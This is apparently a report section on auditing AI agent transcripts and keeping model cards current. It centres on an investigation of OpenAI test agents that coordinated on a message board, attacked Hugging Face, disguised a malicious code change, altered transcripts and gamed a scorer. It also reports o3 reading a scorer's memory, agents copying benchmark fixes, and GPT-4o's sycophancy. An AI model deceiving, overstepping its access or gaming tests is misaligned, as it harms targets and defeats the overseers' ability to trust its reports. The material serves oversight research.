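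AI models read much faster than people. On the investigators' last visit, OpenAI let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that limit, one pass through 6.5 billion tokens would take about 16 minutes. But a single AI agent could take in only a tiny fraction of the material, so the investigators used teams in which some agents read the transcripts and others managed the work.

These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. At 500 words a page, a thousand pages take about 33 hours to read, or about five and a half hours a day for six days. The investigators had the agents search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, but did not have time to read much of the final results for three of the twelve.

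### Choosing the transcripts

OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts during the first visit. It had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the security flaws the agents had exploited. A search like this finds transcripts that match what the searcher already knows, so it may miss agents whose role in the break-in nobody has noticed yet.

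To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for their authors in the transcripts. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three of these. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

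For the third visit, OpenAI used a broader and simpler rule. It supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address followed by "zz", the letters agents put at the start of their messages. The rule matched 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It selected agents that had used the board for any purpose.

The larger set changed the investigators' account of events. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was part of the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of work assignments to others. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the team did not learn this agent's story or the broad structure of the agents' projects until the third visit. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the team would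 have had less than a third of the relevant activity and no good way to tell what they had missed.

### Rebuilding times and authors

The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. Without the action times, the investigators couldn't tell which of two agents had made a discovery first, or whether an agent had read a message before it acted.

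They estimated the time of each step from moments when an agent happened to learn the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They assumed that steps between two known times were evenly spaced. Suppose an agent saw that it was 10:00 at step 200 and 10:30 at step 260. Step 220 is a third of the way along, so its estimated time is 10:10.

To test the method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden one usually had another close by. Where known times were scarce, the estimates could be off by hours, and the worst was off by about nine. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates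 were within a few minutes of them. The estimates stood in for a time field that ordinary logging software fills in automatically.

The investigators repeated their sampling test on the full set of transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and told an AI agent to search exhaustively for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, it found the likely author but not the action, in some cases because the transcript broke off too early or had lost a section when the agent's computer reset. It found neither for the last message.

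This test works because the board and the transcripts are separate records. If OpenAI had left out an important agent, its messages would still have been on the board without a matching transcript. But the test can't reveal a missing agent that only read the board, and OpenAI supplied both records.

The investigators concluded that their transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the messages and a little over 90 per cent of the activity. These figures are rough because they rest on a sample of 100. One failure in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95 per cent, and 93 successes in 100 are compatible with a true share anywhere from 86 to 97 per cent. Agents had also altered parts of some transcripts, apparently only in small tests, so even a complete transcript was not always an accurate record of what an agent did.

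### What the AI analysts got wrong

The investigators found several kinds of error in the AI agents' work. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Errors of judgement were harder to catch. During the attack, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and labelled it as something harmless. The AI analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the matter, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

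Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the agents' own reasoning often swayed it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, which carries a New York Times report. The agents' private jargon, such as "poisoned" and "ResetNexus", also confused the AI analysts. Agents called themselves poisoned if they had already seen the answer to their task in a way they thought would disqualify them.

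Caution was also needed because the main model used for the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models behind the attack, though it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents involved. The investigators saw no sign of deception in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed it.

The team checked the most important claims by hand and rewrote its instructions to the AI agents, which helped somewhat. Checking a claim against its source can show that the claim is false, but it is much less useful for finding events the agents never reported. The team could not read enough of the transcripts to look for such events itself.

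Even so, Wijk and colleagues say that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. They think that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but the reading-time calculation shows that reading the transcripts would have taken far longer than they had. Greenblatt believes that the problem is getting worse because agents' ability to pursue large, unwanted projects is growing faster than AI's usefulness in understanding them. He also points out that the agents in this incident reasoned and communicated in ordinary language, which later models may not do.

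### Who set the terms of the investigation?

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or cooperation, and the influence of the test itself. Although the agreed period began on 26 June, the investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI wiped the server's message board on 6 July. They could study the records only at OpenAI's offices. They could not question the unreleased model that made up about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

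OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the models' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, told the New York Times that the investigation covered only a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI had dealt with it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI employee, rejected trade secrets as a reason for restricting access. She argued that outside inspectors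 examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though the companies that make them also care about their intellectual property.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. The agreement with OpenAI left out three questions from the proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

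The investigators took no fee, but they explain in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies. They did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

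OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. When they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, raised their processing limit tenfold and eventually supplied the larger set of transcripts. The investigators had proposed a broader set of data after the first visit, but OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because collecting it would take too long. They got something close to it two weeks later. The quality of the final report therefore depended a lot on OpenAI's cooperation. A company with more to hide could have stopped after the first two days without breaking the agreement.

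### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face, the target of the same attack, investigated it using a much shorter record. The company recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions between 9 and 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to its account as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The actions came mainly from logs on an outside code sandbox, a rented computing environment that the agents had taken over and used as a base, rather than from Hugging Face's own servers.

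At 30 seconds each, a person could read 17,600 log entries in about 147 hours, or less than four working weeks. This estimate is optimistic, since someone also had to decode the hidden contents of many commands and match events across several systems. Most entries recorded failed attempts, which made the few successful ones hard to find. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's view that reconstruction by hand was impractical. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it ran AI agents over the whole action log instead. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) highlights the company's warning that AI attackers increase both the speed of an attack and the amount of evidence defenders have to interpret.

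Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to help with its analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests, so it used a Chinese model, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. OpenAI's filters also blocked the METR and Redwood team's requests until OpenAI switched the filters off. Requests from someone studying an attack can closely resemble requests from someone preparing one, so a company that expects to need AI for its investigations should probably check beforehand that its chosen model will read malicious code.

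The action log was better evidence of what had happened than of why. Hugging Face inferred that "the agent" had wanted to steal the answers to its test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the chains of thought, found about 700 agents. Most seemed to be looking for information about how the automated scorer worked, because they already had a way to calculate the answers but thought the scorer might reject them. Wijk and colleagues relied partly on error-prone AI analysis to infer this motive, but Hugging Face had no chains of thought to consult.

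### Methods for long transcripts

Ordinary companies need shortcuts too. If the furniture shop's agent handles 10,000 conversations a week and each takes three minutes to read, reading them all would take more than twelve full-time employees. The shop can use five methods to decide what to read and how much to trust a summary of the rest.

**Searching** for a word, an error code or a tool's name takes the least effort. At the shop, a reviewer might list every conversation in which the agent used "cancel order" after the customer had asked for a refund. In the METR and Redwood investigation, searching for the "zz" prefix narrowed the server's 20 million entries to the 1.2 million that the team worked with. The team and an OpenAI researcher also examined the excluded entries and confirmed that they did not look like messages. This check matters because search results don't show whether the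 reviewer chose the right word. The agents had also communicated in other places, and the investigators discovered one only by accident, while searching for attempts to delete messages.

**Clustering** groups similar passages so that a reviewer can read a few from each group. It suits problems that nobody has thought to search for. The shop might find a group of conversations in which customers write back to ask where the rest of their order is. The amount of reading it saves varies. Hugging Face's clusters averaged fewer than three actions each. The categories can also be unreliable. An AI agent sorted the message board into 56 kinds of work for the METR and Redwood team, but the classifier confused two of the main categories so often that the investigators merged them.

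**AI scanners** apply the same question to every transcript, such as "Did the agent cancel items that the customer wanted to keep?" They can recognise behaviour that people describe in different ways, but they make mistakes, so a reviewer needs to compare their answers with people's. Suppose staff read 200 random conversations about refunds and find the fault in 20. The scanner flags 25 of the 200, 16 of them correctly.

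- Precision, the share of flags that are correct: 16 ÷ 25 = 64%
- Recall, the share of faults that the scanner finds: 16 ÷ 20 = 80%

If the scanner flags 160 of 1,300 further conversations, about 102 of the flags should be correct (160 × 0.64). Since it finds only 80 per cent of the faults (its recall), the true total is probably about 128 (102 ÷ 0.8). But 20 known faults are too few to measure recall well. True recall could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent, which would put the total between about 109 and 183. Reviewers who check only the flagged conversations can measure precision but not recall.

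**Random sampling** lets reviewers measure recall and protects against the searcher's assumptions, but it is poor at finding rare events. If a reviewer reads 100 random transcripts out of 1,300 and finds no sign of some behaviour, the behaviour could still occur in about 3 per cent of the full set, or nearly 40 transcripts. (A sample of 100 would miss behaviour that common about one time in 20, since 0.97<sup>100</sup> is about 0.05.) Small samples are more useful for common behaviour. The METR and Redwood team examined 30 random agents and found that nine had received work that originated with the same coordinating agent. The true share might be anywhere from 15 to 49 per cent, but even at 15 per cent, one agent had considerable influence.

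**Links to the source** let a reviewer check a summary without repeating the analysis. Each claim should point to the exact transcript passage that supports it. The METR and Redwood report shows what happens without such links. The METR and Redwood researchers added some episodes after they had left OpenAI's offices and could no longer open the transcripts. In one footnote they say they lost track of which agent had written a quoted piece of reasoning. In another they say they cannot confirm that an agent carried out the experiment it had agreed to, because the AI analyst's summary was unclear on this. A real passage can still mislead out of context, so the reviewer should also read some of the surrounding text.

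Several tools combine these methods. Docent, from the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, finds and groups passages that match a researcher's plain-language description of a behaviour. Inspect Scout, a companion to the Inspect testing framework, runs scanners over large sets of transcripts, links their results to particular messages and compares them with human labels. The seven-step guide by Dubois and colleagues sets out a standard procedure for this kind of work, with code examples for Inspect Scout.

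At the shop, such a procedure might begin with a precise question and a check that no conversations are missing from the data. Someone would then read a few dozen conversations before writing a scanner, because people who start with the scanner tend to look only for the fault they expect. After testing the scanner against human labels, the shop would run it on all the conversations and read a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged ones. The shop should test the scanner again whenever the agent changes, since a new version may fail in a way the old labels don't cover.

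There is little evidence on how much these tools improve people's decisions. The small trial of XAGEN, the flowchart display for groups of agents, measured participants' opinions rather than the errors they found. Even a scanner with high recall may not help much if its users accept its explanations without opening the transcript.

### When reading the logs changes a result

Some people who oversee agents, like the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interview study, mostly review the finished product. This can be sensible because a developer can run the code and see whether it does what she wanted. It is riskier when the result looks the same whether or not the agent did the work properly.

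Benchmark scores often don't show how an agent got its results. In ExploitGym, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of text (the flag) by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Within hours, the agents on the message board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained the flag, though the agents believed it did, so Wijk and colleagues think they could have got a perfect score just by submitting the calculated flags. Anyone who saw only the scores would have thought the agents were extraordinarily good at hacking.

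The test's creators estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. This was unintentional, but it gives reviewers an easy check. If an agent passes a task that nobody could solve honestly, its transcript is a good one to read first.

METR found similar cheating in 2025 when it tested OpenAI's o3 model on research engineering tasks. In one task, the model had to make a program run faster. It searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated, and returned that instead of doing the calculation. METR found attempts to cheat in about 30 per cent of o3's runs on that set of tasks. It counted these runs as failures because a high score from such a run measures the model's skill at fooling the scoring software.

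Logs can also reveal mistakes by the people running a test. In 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by Princeton University researchers, ran agents more than 21,000 times across nine benchmarks and used Docent to search the logs. The search found that some agents had looked up the benchmark online instead of solving the task. It also found that the software for one customer-service test had included examples from the test itself, which gave agents an unfair advantage, so the researchers dropped those results.

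Other errors make agents look less capable than they are. This happened when agents refused to continue with Dubois and colleagues' computer-security puzzles, and it can also happen when a software package is missing. A laboratory that uses such a test to decide whether a model is dangerous could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

A flaw in a test can leave its rankings unchanged. In 2025, researchers discovered that some agents taking SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, had searched a project's stored history and found the official fix for the bug they were supposed to repair. The test's maintainers closed the loophole and said it had affected only a small fraction of runs. They could estimate this because many agents' transcripts were public. If the developers had published only scores, the maintainers would have had to rerun the tests.

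## How do model cards go out of date?

A reviewer judges whether an agent's actions were normal by comparing the transcript with the model card and other documents that describe how the system should behave. The comparison is reliable only if those documents still match the system in use. The furniture shop's head of risk approved the refund agent in March, partly because of the supplier's model card. By October the card could mislead her in four ways, even if every statement in it was true in March.

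| What changes | At the shop | Who probably notices first |
|---|---|---|
| The model, under the same name | The supplier updates the model it rents to the shop | The supplier |
| The prompts, tools or safeguards around the model | Developers let the agent pay refunds on its own | The shop's developers |
| The use | Staff let the agent answer complaints about injuries from broken furniture | Customer service |
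| The value of the evidence | Researchers discover that a test cited in the card was faulty | Outside researchers |

The head of risk doesn't appear in the last column, so in each case she depends on somebody telling her.

### The model changes under the same name

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, without changing the model's name. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

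This was one of five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle, so it did not announce the update, and it later conceded that its release notes had said too little. The company describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches". The GPT-4o launch documents available that weekend described a model that behaved noticeably differently from the one then in use under the same name.

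A model card revised on 25 April from OpenAI's test results would have been current but would still have omitted the model's sycophancy. The automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to launch. When OpenAI restored the earlier version, the older documents became accurate again without anyone editing them.

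Two years earlier, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) had measured changes of this kind in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, putting the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their original test, which used 500 prime numbers, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6 per cent as prime in March and 2.4 per cent in June. Scientific American reported these figures in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

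The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get a perfect score without doing any mathematics. They found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite" (not prime). They interpreted this as a change in the model's behavior rather than its ability.

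Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 composite numbers as well.

| GPT-4's accuracy on 1,000 numbers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Told to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Asked only for the answer | 59.6% | 51.0% |

The June results support the objection, because that version called nearly all of the numbers composite when told to reason step by step, which scores about 50 per cent on a balanced test. The March results fit it less well, since a model that always guessed "prime" could not have scored 84 per cent. Most of the gap comes from that instruction. The March version followed it, with answers averaging 638 characters, while the June version ignored it and averaged about four. GPT-3.5 improved instead, from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

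The dispute over whether the model lost ability matters less to a reviewer than to the researchers. Either way, a company whose software relied on that instruction would have got much worse answers in June, and a document describing the March version would have misled the company's staff.

Customers can protect themselves by using a version with a date in its name, provided that the supplier doesn't change it. On Google's developer forum, the user H_Express complained that Google had redirected the main address for a dated preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and had not officially said whether dated versions stay fixed. This is one customer's account, but it shows why a contract that specifies a version number may also need a promise from the supplier not to change that version.

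### The software around the model changes

Late on the Sunday night, before OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. OpenAI says this was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. The model's behaviour therefore changed once because of new training and again, a few days later, because of new instructions. A model card that covers only the model would leave out the second change.

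Changes to tools and permissions can matter more. When the shop's developers let the agent pay refunds, or when Delta gave its assistant the power to cancel trips, the underlying model may not have changed. If so, the supplier's card is still correct, but the customer's own approval was based on a description of a less capable system. Similarly, if a card reports how often a model gives dangerous advice with a safety filter on, and the shop turns the filter off because it keeps blocking complaints about injuries, the reported figure no longer applies to the shop.

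Test scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model. The research group Epoch AI runs many models on a coding test called SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says that the group significantly upgraded its harness for the test in February 2026. Scores from before and after the upgrade are therefore for different combinations of model and harness. If a card gives a score without naming the harness, the shop can't tell how far the result applies to its own agent.

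### People find a new use for it

OpenAI also learned from the GPT-4o episode that people were using ChatGPT differently. It writes that they had begun to ask for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. An over-agreeable model is far more dangerous when someone asks whether to stop taking a medicine than when someone wants comments on an email.

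After such a shift in use, the old test results are still correct for the uses they covered, but they don't cover the new ones. A reviewer won't learn of the shift from release notes, because nothing was released. The evidence is in the logs of what users ask, which the people who write the documentation may never see.

### The evidence loses its value

A score can also become misleading even when the model, its software and its use stay the same. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as an improved version of an older coding benchmark. Each of its 500 problems is a real bug from one of 12 open-source projects. The model is given a description of the bug and the code, and must write a fix that passes a set of hidden tests. Developers soon quoted the score in most major model releases.

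On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded details that a correct repair didn't need. One accepted only repairs containing a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned.
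- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra features that the description had left out.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

Those percentages come from 138 problems that a strong model found hard, so they don't apply to all 500. But 59.4 per cent of the 138 is 82 problems, about 16 per cent of the whole test. If nobody could solve these 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

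OpenAI also found that the benchmark could overstate a model's ability. The problems and their solutions are public, so they can end up in training data. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Because faulty tests lower a score and memorised answers raise it, a reader can't correct an old score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

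In February, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. It withdrew that advice on 8 July 2026, The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Engineers counted 249 broken tasks, while a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200. Some tests were too strict, and others were so loose that incomplete repairs passed. A developer who followed the February advice would have had a model card with discredited evidence again within five months.

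### Late, thin and missing cards

An outdated model card is harder to spot than one that is late, sparse or missing, because it looks finished. Critics often complain about those publication failures, which a reviewer can usually see.

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the documentation was "forthcoming". Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that a six-page card came out about three weeks after the release, and that an expert on AI governance called it "meager" and "worrisome". A longer report came out in late June. Google DeepMind's own list, *Model cards*, dates the card's last update to 27 June 2025.

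*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter about the delay that August. In the letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, they accused Google of breaking a 2024 promise to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested its models. Part of the disagreement was about when a model counts as released. Google had promised the detailed report for the final version, but the lawmakers wanted companies to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.

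Nolan also mentions Meta's card for Llama 4, which researchers criticised as similarly brief, and OpenAI's decision not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". A late card can also leave customers relying on an outdated one. For the first three weeks, a customer assessing Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had nothing better than the card for an earlier Gemini model.

### What studies of model cards measure

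Most research on the subject examines whether model cards exist and what they contain. Hugging Face is convenient for this because anyone can download the cards for the models it hosts.

For *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) collected the cards for all 55,280 models on the site on 4 July 2022. Only 21,902 models (39.62 per cent) had a non-empty card. Two of the researchers sorted the contents of 378 random cards by hand. Nearly all had a section with basic details of the model, but only 31 per cent had one on versions and 0.3 per cent on ethical considerations. If a card has no version information, its reader can't easily check whether it matches the model she has.

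Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, repeated the count three months later on a larger set and found cards for 32,111 of 74,970 models, or 42.8 per cent. These models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. Using keywords to detect sections, the researchers found that about 74 per cent of cards covered training, 17 per cent limitations and 15 per cent evaluation. Even among the 100 most downloaded models, only 39 per cent of cards had a section on limitations. Only about 8 per cent of sections on uses warned against improper ones, so reviewers get little help in recognising when a new use falls outside the original plan.

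The same team added cards to 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. A Hugging Face employee spent about 40 minutes on each card and wrote roughly 600 words. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models they left unchanged. For one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 11 to 48 per cent. For the other 26, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent, no more than in the comparison group. The researchers suspect that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the larger batch. Even if the cards did raise downloads by 29 per cent in the smaller batch, downloads don't measure whether users understood the models better or used them more safely.

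Liang and colleagues recommend model cards partly because developers can update them more easily than academic papers, but they did not check whether developers do. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) come closer to answering that question in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*. They examined the change history of 52,227 language models up to March 2024 and counted almost 1.3 million changes to files.

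| Type of file | Share of all changes | Share of models with such a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 41% | 33% |
| Data and configuration | 34% | 33% |
| Documentation | 11% | 26% |

Developers changed the models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, nearly four times as often as the documentation. Only 6.6 per cent of the models had a version number in their names. These version numbers weren't very informative, as the researchers found no significant difference between the kinds of change behind a major version and a minor one.

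Outdated documentation would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the cards were wrong. A developer may upload the same weights in a new format, or add a large model in several pieces, without changing how the model behaves. One edit to a card may also cover many changes to the weights. To measure outdated cards directly, researchers would have to test a sample of current models and compare the results with their cards. None of these three studies did so.

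Newer surveys cover the large developers that the Hugging Face counts mostly leave out. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, although the researchers had also changed some of the questions and companies. The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 agents and found that only four had their own system card. This result may be more worrying for the furniture shop, which needs to know about the agent as well as the model. Both indexes measure disclosure, so neither gives the share of published documents that are out of date.

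### How often is a card accurate?

Without direct measurements, a simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose changes to a system arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per month, and the developer revises the card every T months. The chance that nothing has changed *t* months after a revision is e<sup>−λt</sup>. The average of this chance over the whole period between revisions is the share of the time that the card is accurate:

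(1 − e<sup>−λT</sup>) ÷ (λT)

With one change a month (λ = 1):

- Card revised yearly: (1 − e<sup>−12</sup>) ÷ 12 ≈ 8%
- Card revised quarterly: (1 − e<sup>−3</sup>) ÷ 3 ≈ 32%

When a card is updated yearly, the first change comes after one month on average, and the card is then wrong for the other eleven. At a random moment in the year, it is about six changes behind.

OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year provide a real rate for comparison.

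| Changes per year | Revised yearly | Revised quarterly | Revised monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8% | 32% | 63% |
| 5 (GPT-4o in ChatGPT) | 20% | 57% | 82% |
| 1 | 63% | 88% | 96% |

The calculation assumes that the card is completely accurate on the day of each revision, that changes come independently and at a steady rate, and that a single change makes the card wrong until the next revision. Real changes often come in batches, since developers tend to save them for a release. For the same number of changes, batching leaves the card accurate for longer. However, the table may overstate the card's accuracy because it counts only updates to the model. New tools, new uses and discredited tests would raise the rate of change.

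Many changes don't matter to a given reviewer. The shop's head of risk can ignore a new greeting or a faster server. If only one change in ten affects anything she relies on, the changes that matter to her come at a rate of 0.1 a month instead of 1, and a card revised yearly is accurate for her 58 per cent of the time. Quarterly revision raises this to 86 per cent.

But someone has to decide which changes matter before knowing their effects. OpenAI thought the April update to GPT-4o was minor enough to release without an announcement, but later listed among its lessons that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

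### What a reviewer approves by mistake

Suppose a school approved ChatGPT for its pupils in early April 2025, after reading the documents from GPT-4o's launch. On the last weekend of that month, a pupil who asked for advice about a quarrel could have received replies that made her angrier, from a version the school had never assessed. The school's approval would still have appeared to cover that version, because OpenAI supplied it under the same name, "GPT-4o".

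At the furniture shop, the mistake is more likely to happen at renewal. The head of risk opens the supplier's card in October, sees the same text as in March and signs again. She is approving, for the first time, an agent that can pay out money without a member of staff being involved and that answers customers with injuries, but she believes she is extending an old decision.

A discredited test score on a model card can mislead two reviewers in opposite directions. A shop manager buying a coding agent wants a high score. If part of that score came from memorised public solutions, she may let the agent change the shop's payment software unsupervised, although it can't have memorised solutions for the shop's private code. A safety reviewer at a laboratory checks whether a model has become dangerously capable, so a low score reassures her. If faulty tests rejected correct work, she could clear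 a model that is more capable than its card suggests. OpenAI uses coding results when it tracks dangerous capabilities, and acknowledges that flawed tests can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release.

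## What have organisations done to keep documentation current?

The furniture shop's head of risk renews her approval in October because nothing in the supplier's card or her own files shows that the agent has changed since March. Companies have several ways to warn her of such a change. Most come from software development, where outdated manuals are an old problem, and they are better at showing that something has changed than at showing whether the change matters.

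### Matching the card to the system

A model card first has to identify the exact version of the model it describes. A name such as "GPT-4o" is not specific enough, because the supplier can change the model behind it. A developer who has the model's files can add a hash to the card, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash will no longer match the one on the card.

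The shop rents its model and never sees the model's files, but it can record the supplier's dated version name and hashes of its own system prompt, tool settings and safety filters. In June, when the developers let the agent pay refunds on its own, the hash of the tool settings would have stopped matching the one in the document that the head of risk had approved.

Developers of ordinary software also signal the size of a change through semantic versioning. In a number such as 2.3.1, the first digit rises when an update may break customers' software, the second when it adds features and the third when it only repairs faults. Hugging Face has no official versioning scheme, and Ajibode and colleagues counted 148 naming practices among the language models they studied there. They also report that 40.87 per cent of changes to weight files appear in neither the version name nor the documentation.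 This figure is uncertain because it is almost identical to the share of all file changes that involved weights, and the two may be the same number.

A change log lists each change by date, with the statements in the card that it affects. The head of risk could read it from March onward. An addendum is a separate document that updates one part of a card without changing the original text. This suits an investigator who wants to know what the company believed at the time, but a reader who finds only the original may never learn that the addendum exists.

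Programs can fill in some of a model card from training and test records, a practice Hugging Face has done much to spread. The company's 2022 *Model Card Guidebook* introduced an updated template, an annotated version of it, and a tool for people who do not program. Hugging Face's training software can also draft a card when training ends. It fills in the training settings, software versions and test results, but it writes "More information needed" under intended uses and limitations, and a developer can publish the draft without completing those sections.

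| Part of the card | What a program can do | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Copy them from the files | Whether the change is big enough to need a new approval |
| Test results | Copy the scores, with the harness and settings | Whether the test still measures anything useful |
| Training data | List the datasets and their versions | Whether the data suits the people the system will affect |
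| Intended use | Count what users actually ask for | Which uses the company accepts responsibility for |
| Known limits | Collect error reports and complaints | Which faults readers need to hear about, and how serious they are |

Winecoff and Bogen found that practitioners often want to automate as much documentation as possible, but that the reasons behind a design decision are hard to capture automatically. They warn that the parts people write by hand, which often matter most for managing risk, are therefore the most likely to become outdated. Partial automation could make a model card more misleading, since this week's date and test scores might appear above a two-year-old description of intended use. Giving each part its own date and the name of the person who last confirmed it would show readers which parts are old.

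### Inventories and release checks

A machine-readable inventory lists the models, datasets and software components a company uses, with their versions and origins. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing software components, now have fields for AI models and data. When someone discovers a fault in a component, a program can search the inventory for every product that contains it.

This could save a lot of work because many models share a base model. The language models that Ajibode and colleagues studied derive from only 299 base models, with an average of about 175 models for each, so one discovery about a base model could make hundreds of cards out of date. But an inventory can only list what developers record, and only 15.6 per cent of the releases gave any information about training data in their files.

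Inventories could also list benchmarks. When OpenAI announced that it no longer trusted SWE-bench Verified, a company with such a list could have found every internal approval that relied on the benchmark's scores.

A release check is stricter. The software that deploys a new version compares its hashes with those on the card and, if they differ, blocks the release until somebody has revised the card and a named reviewer has approved it. This would have delayed the shop's June change until the head of risk had seen it. It would not have stopped the supplier from updating the rented model, or customer service from letting the agent answer complaints about injuries, because the shop released nothing in either case. Those changes need another trigger, such as a review date or a regular check of what customers ask.

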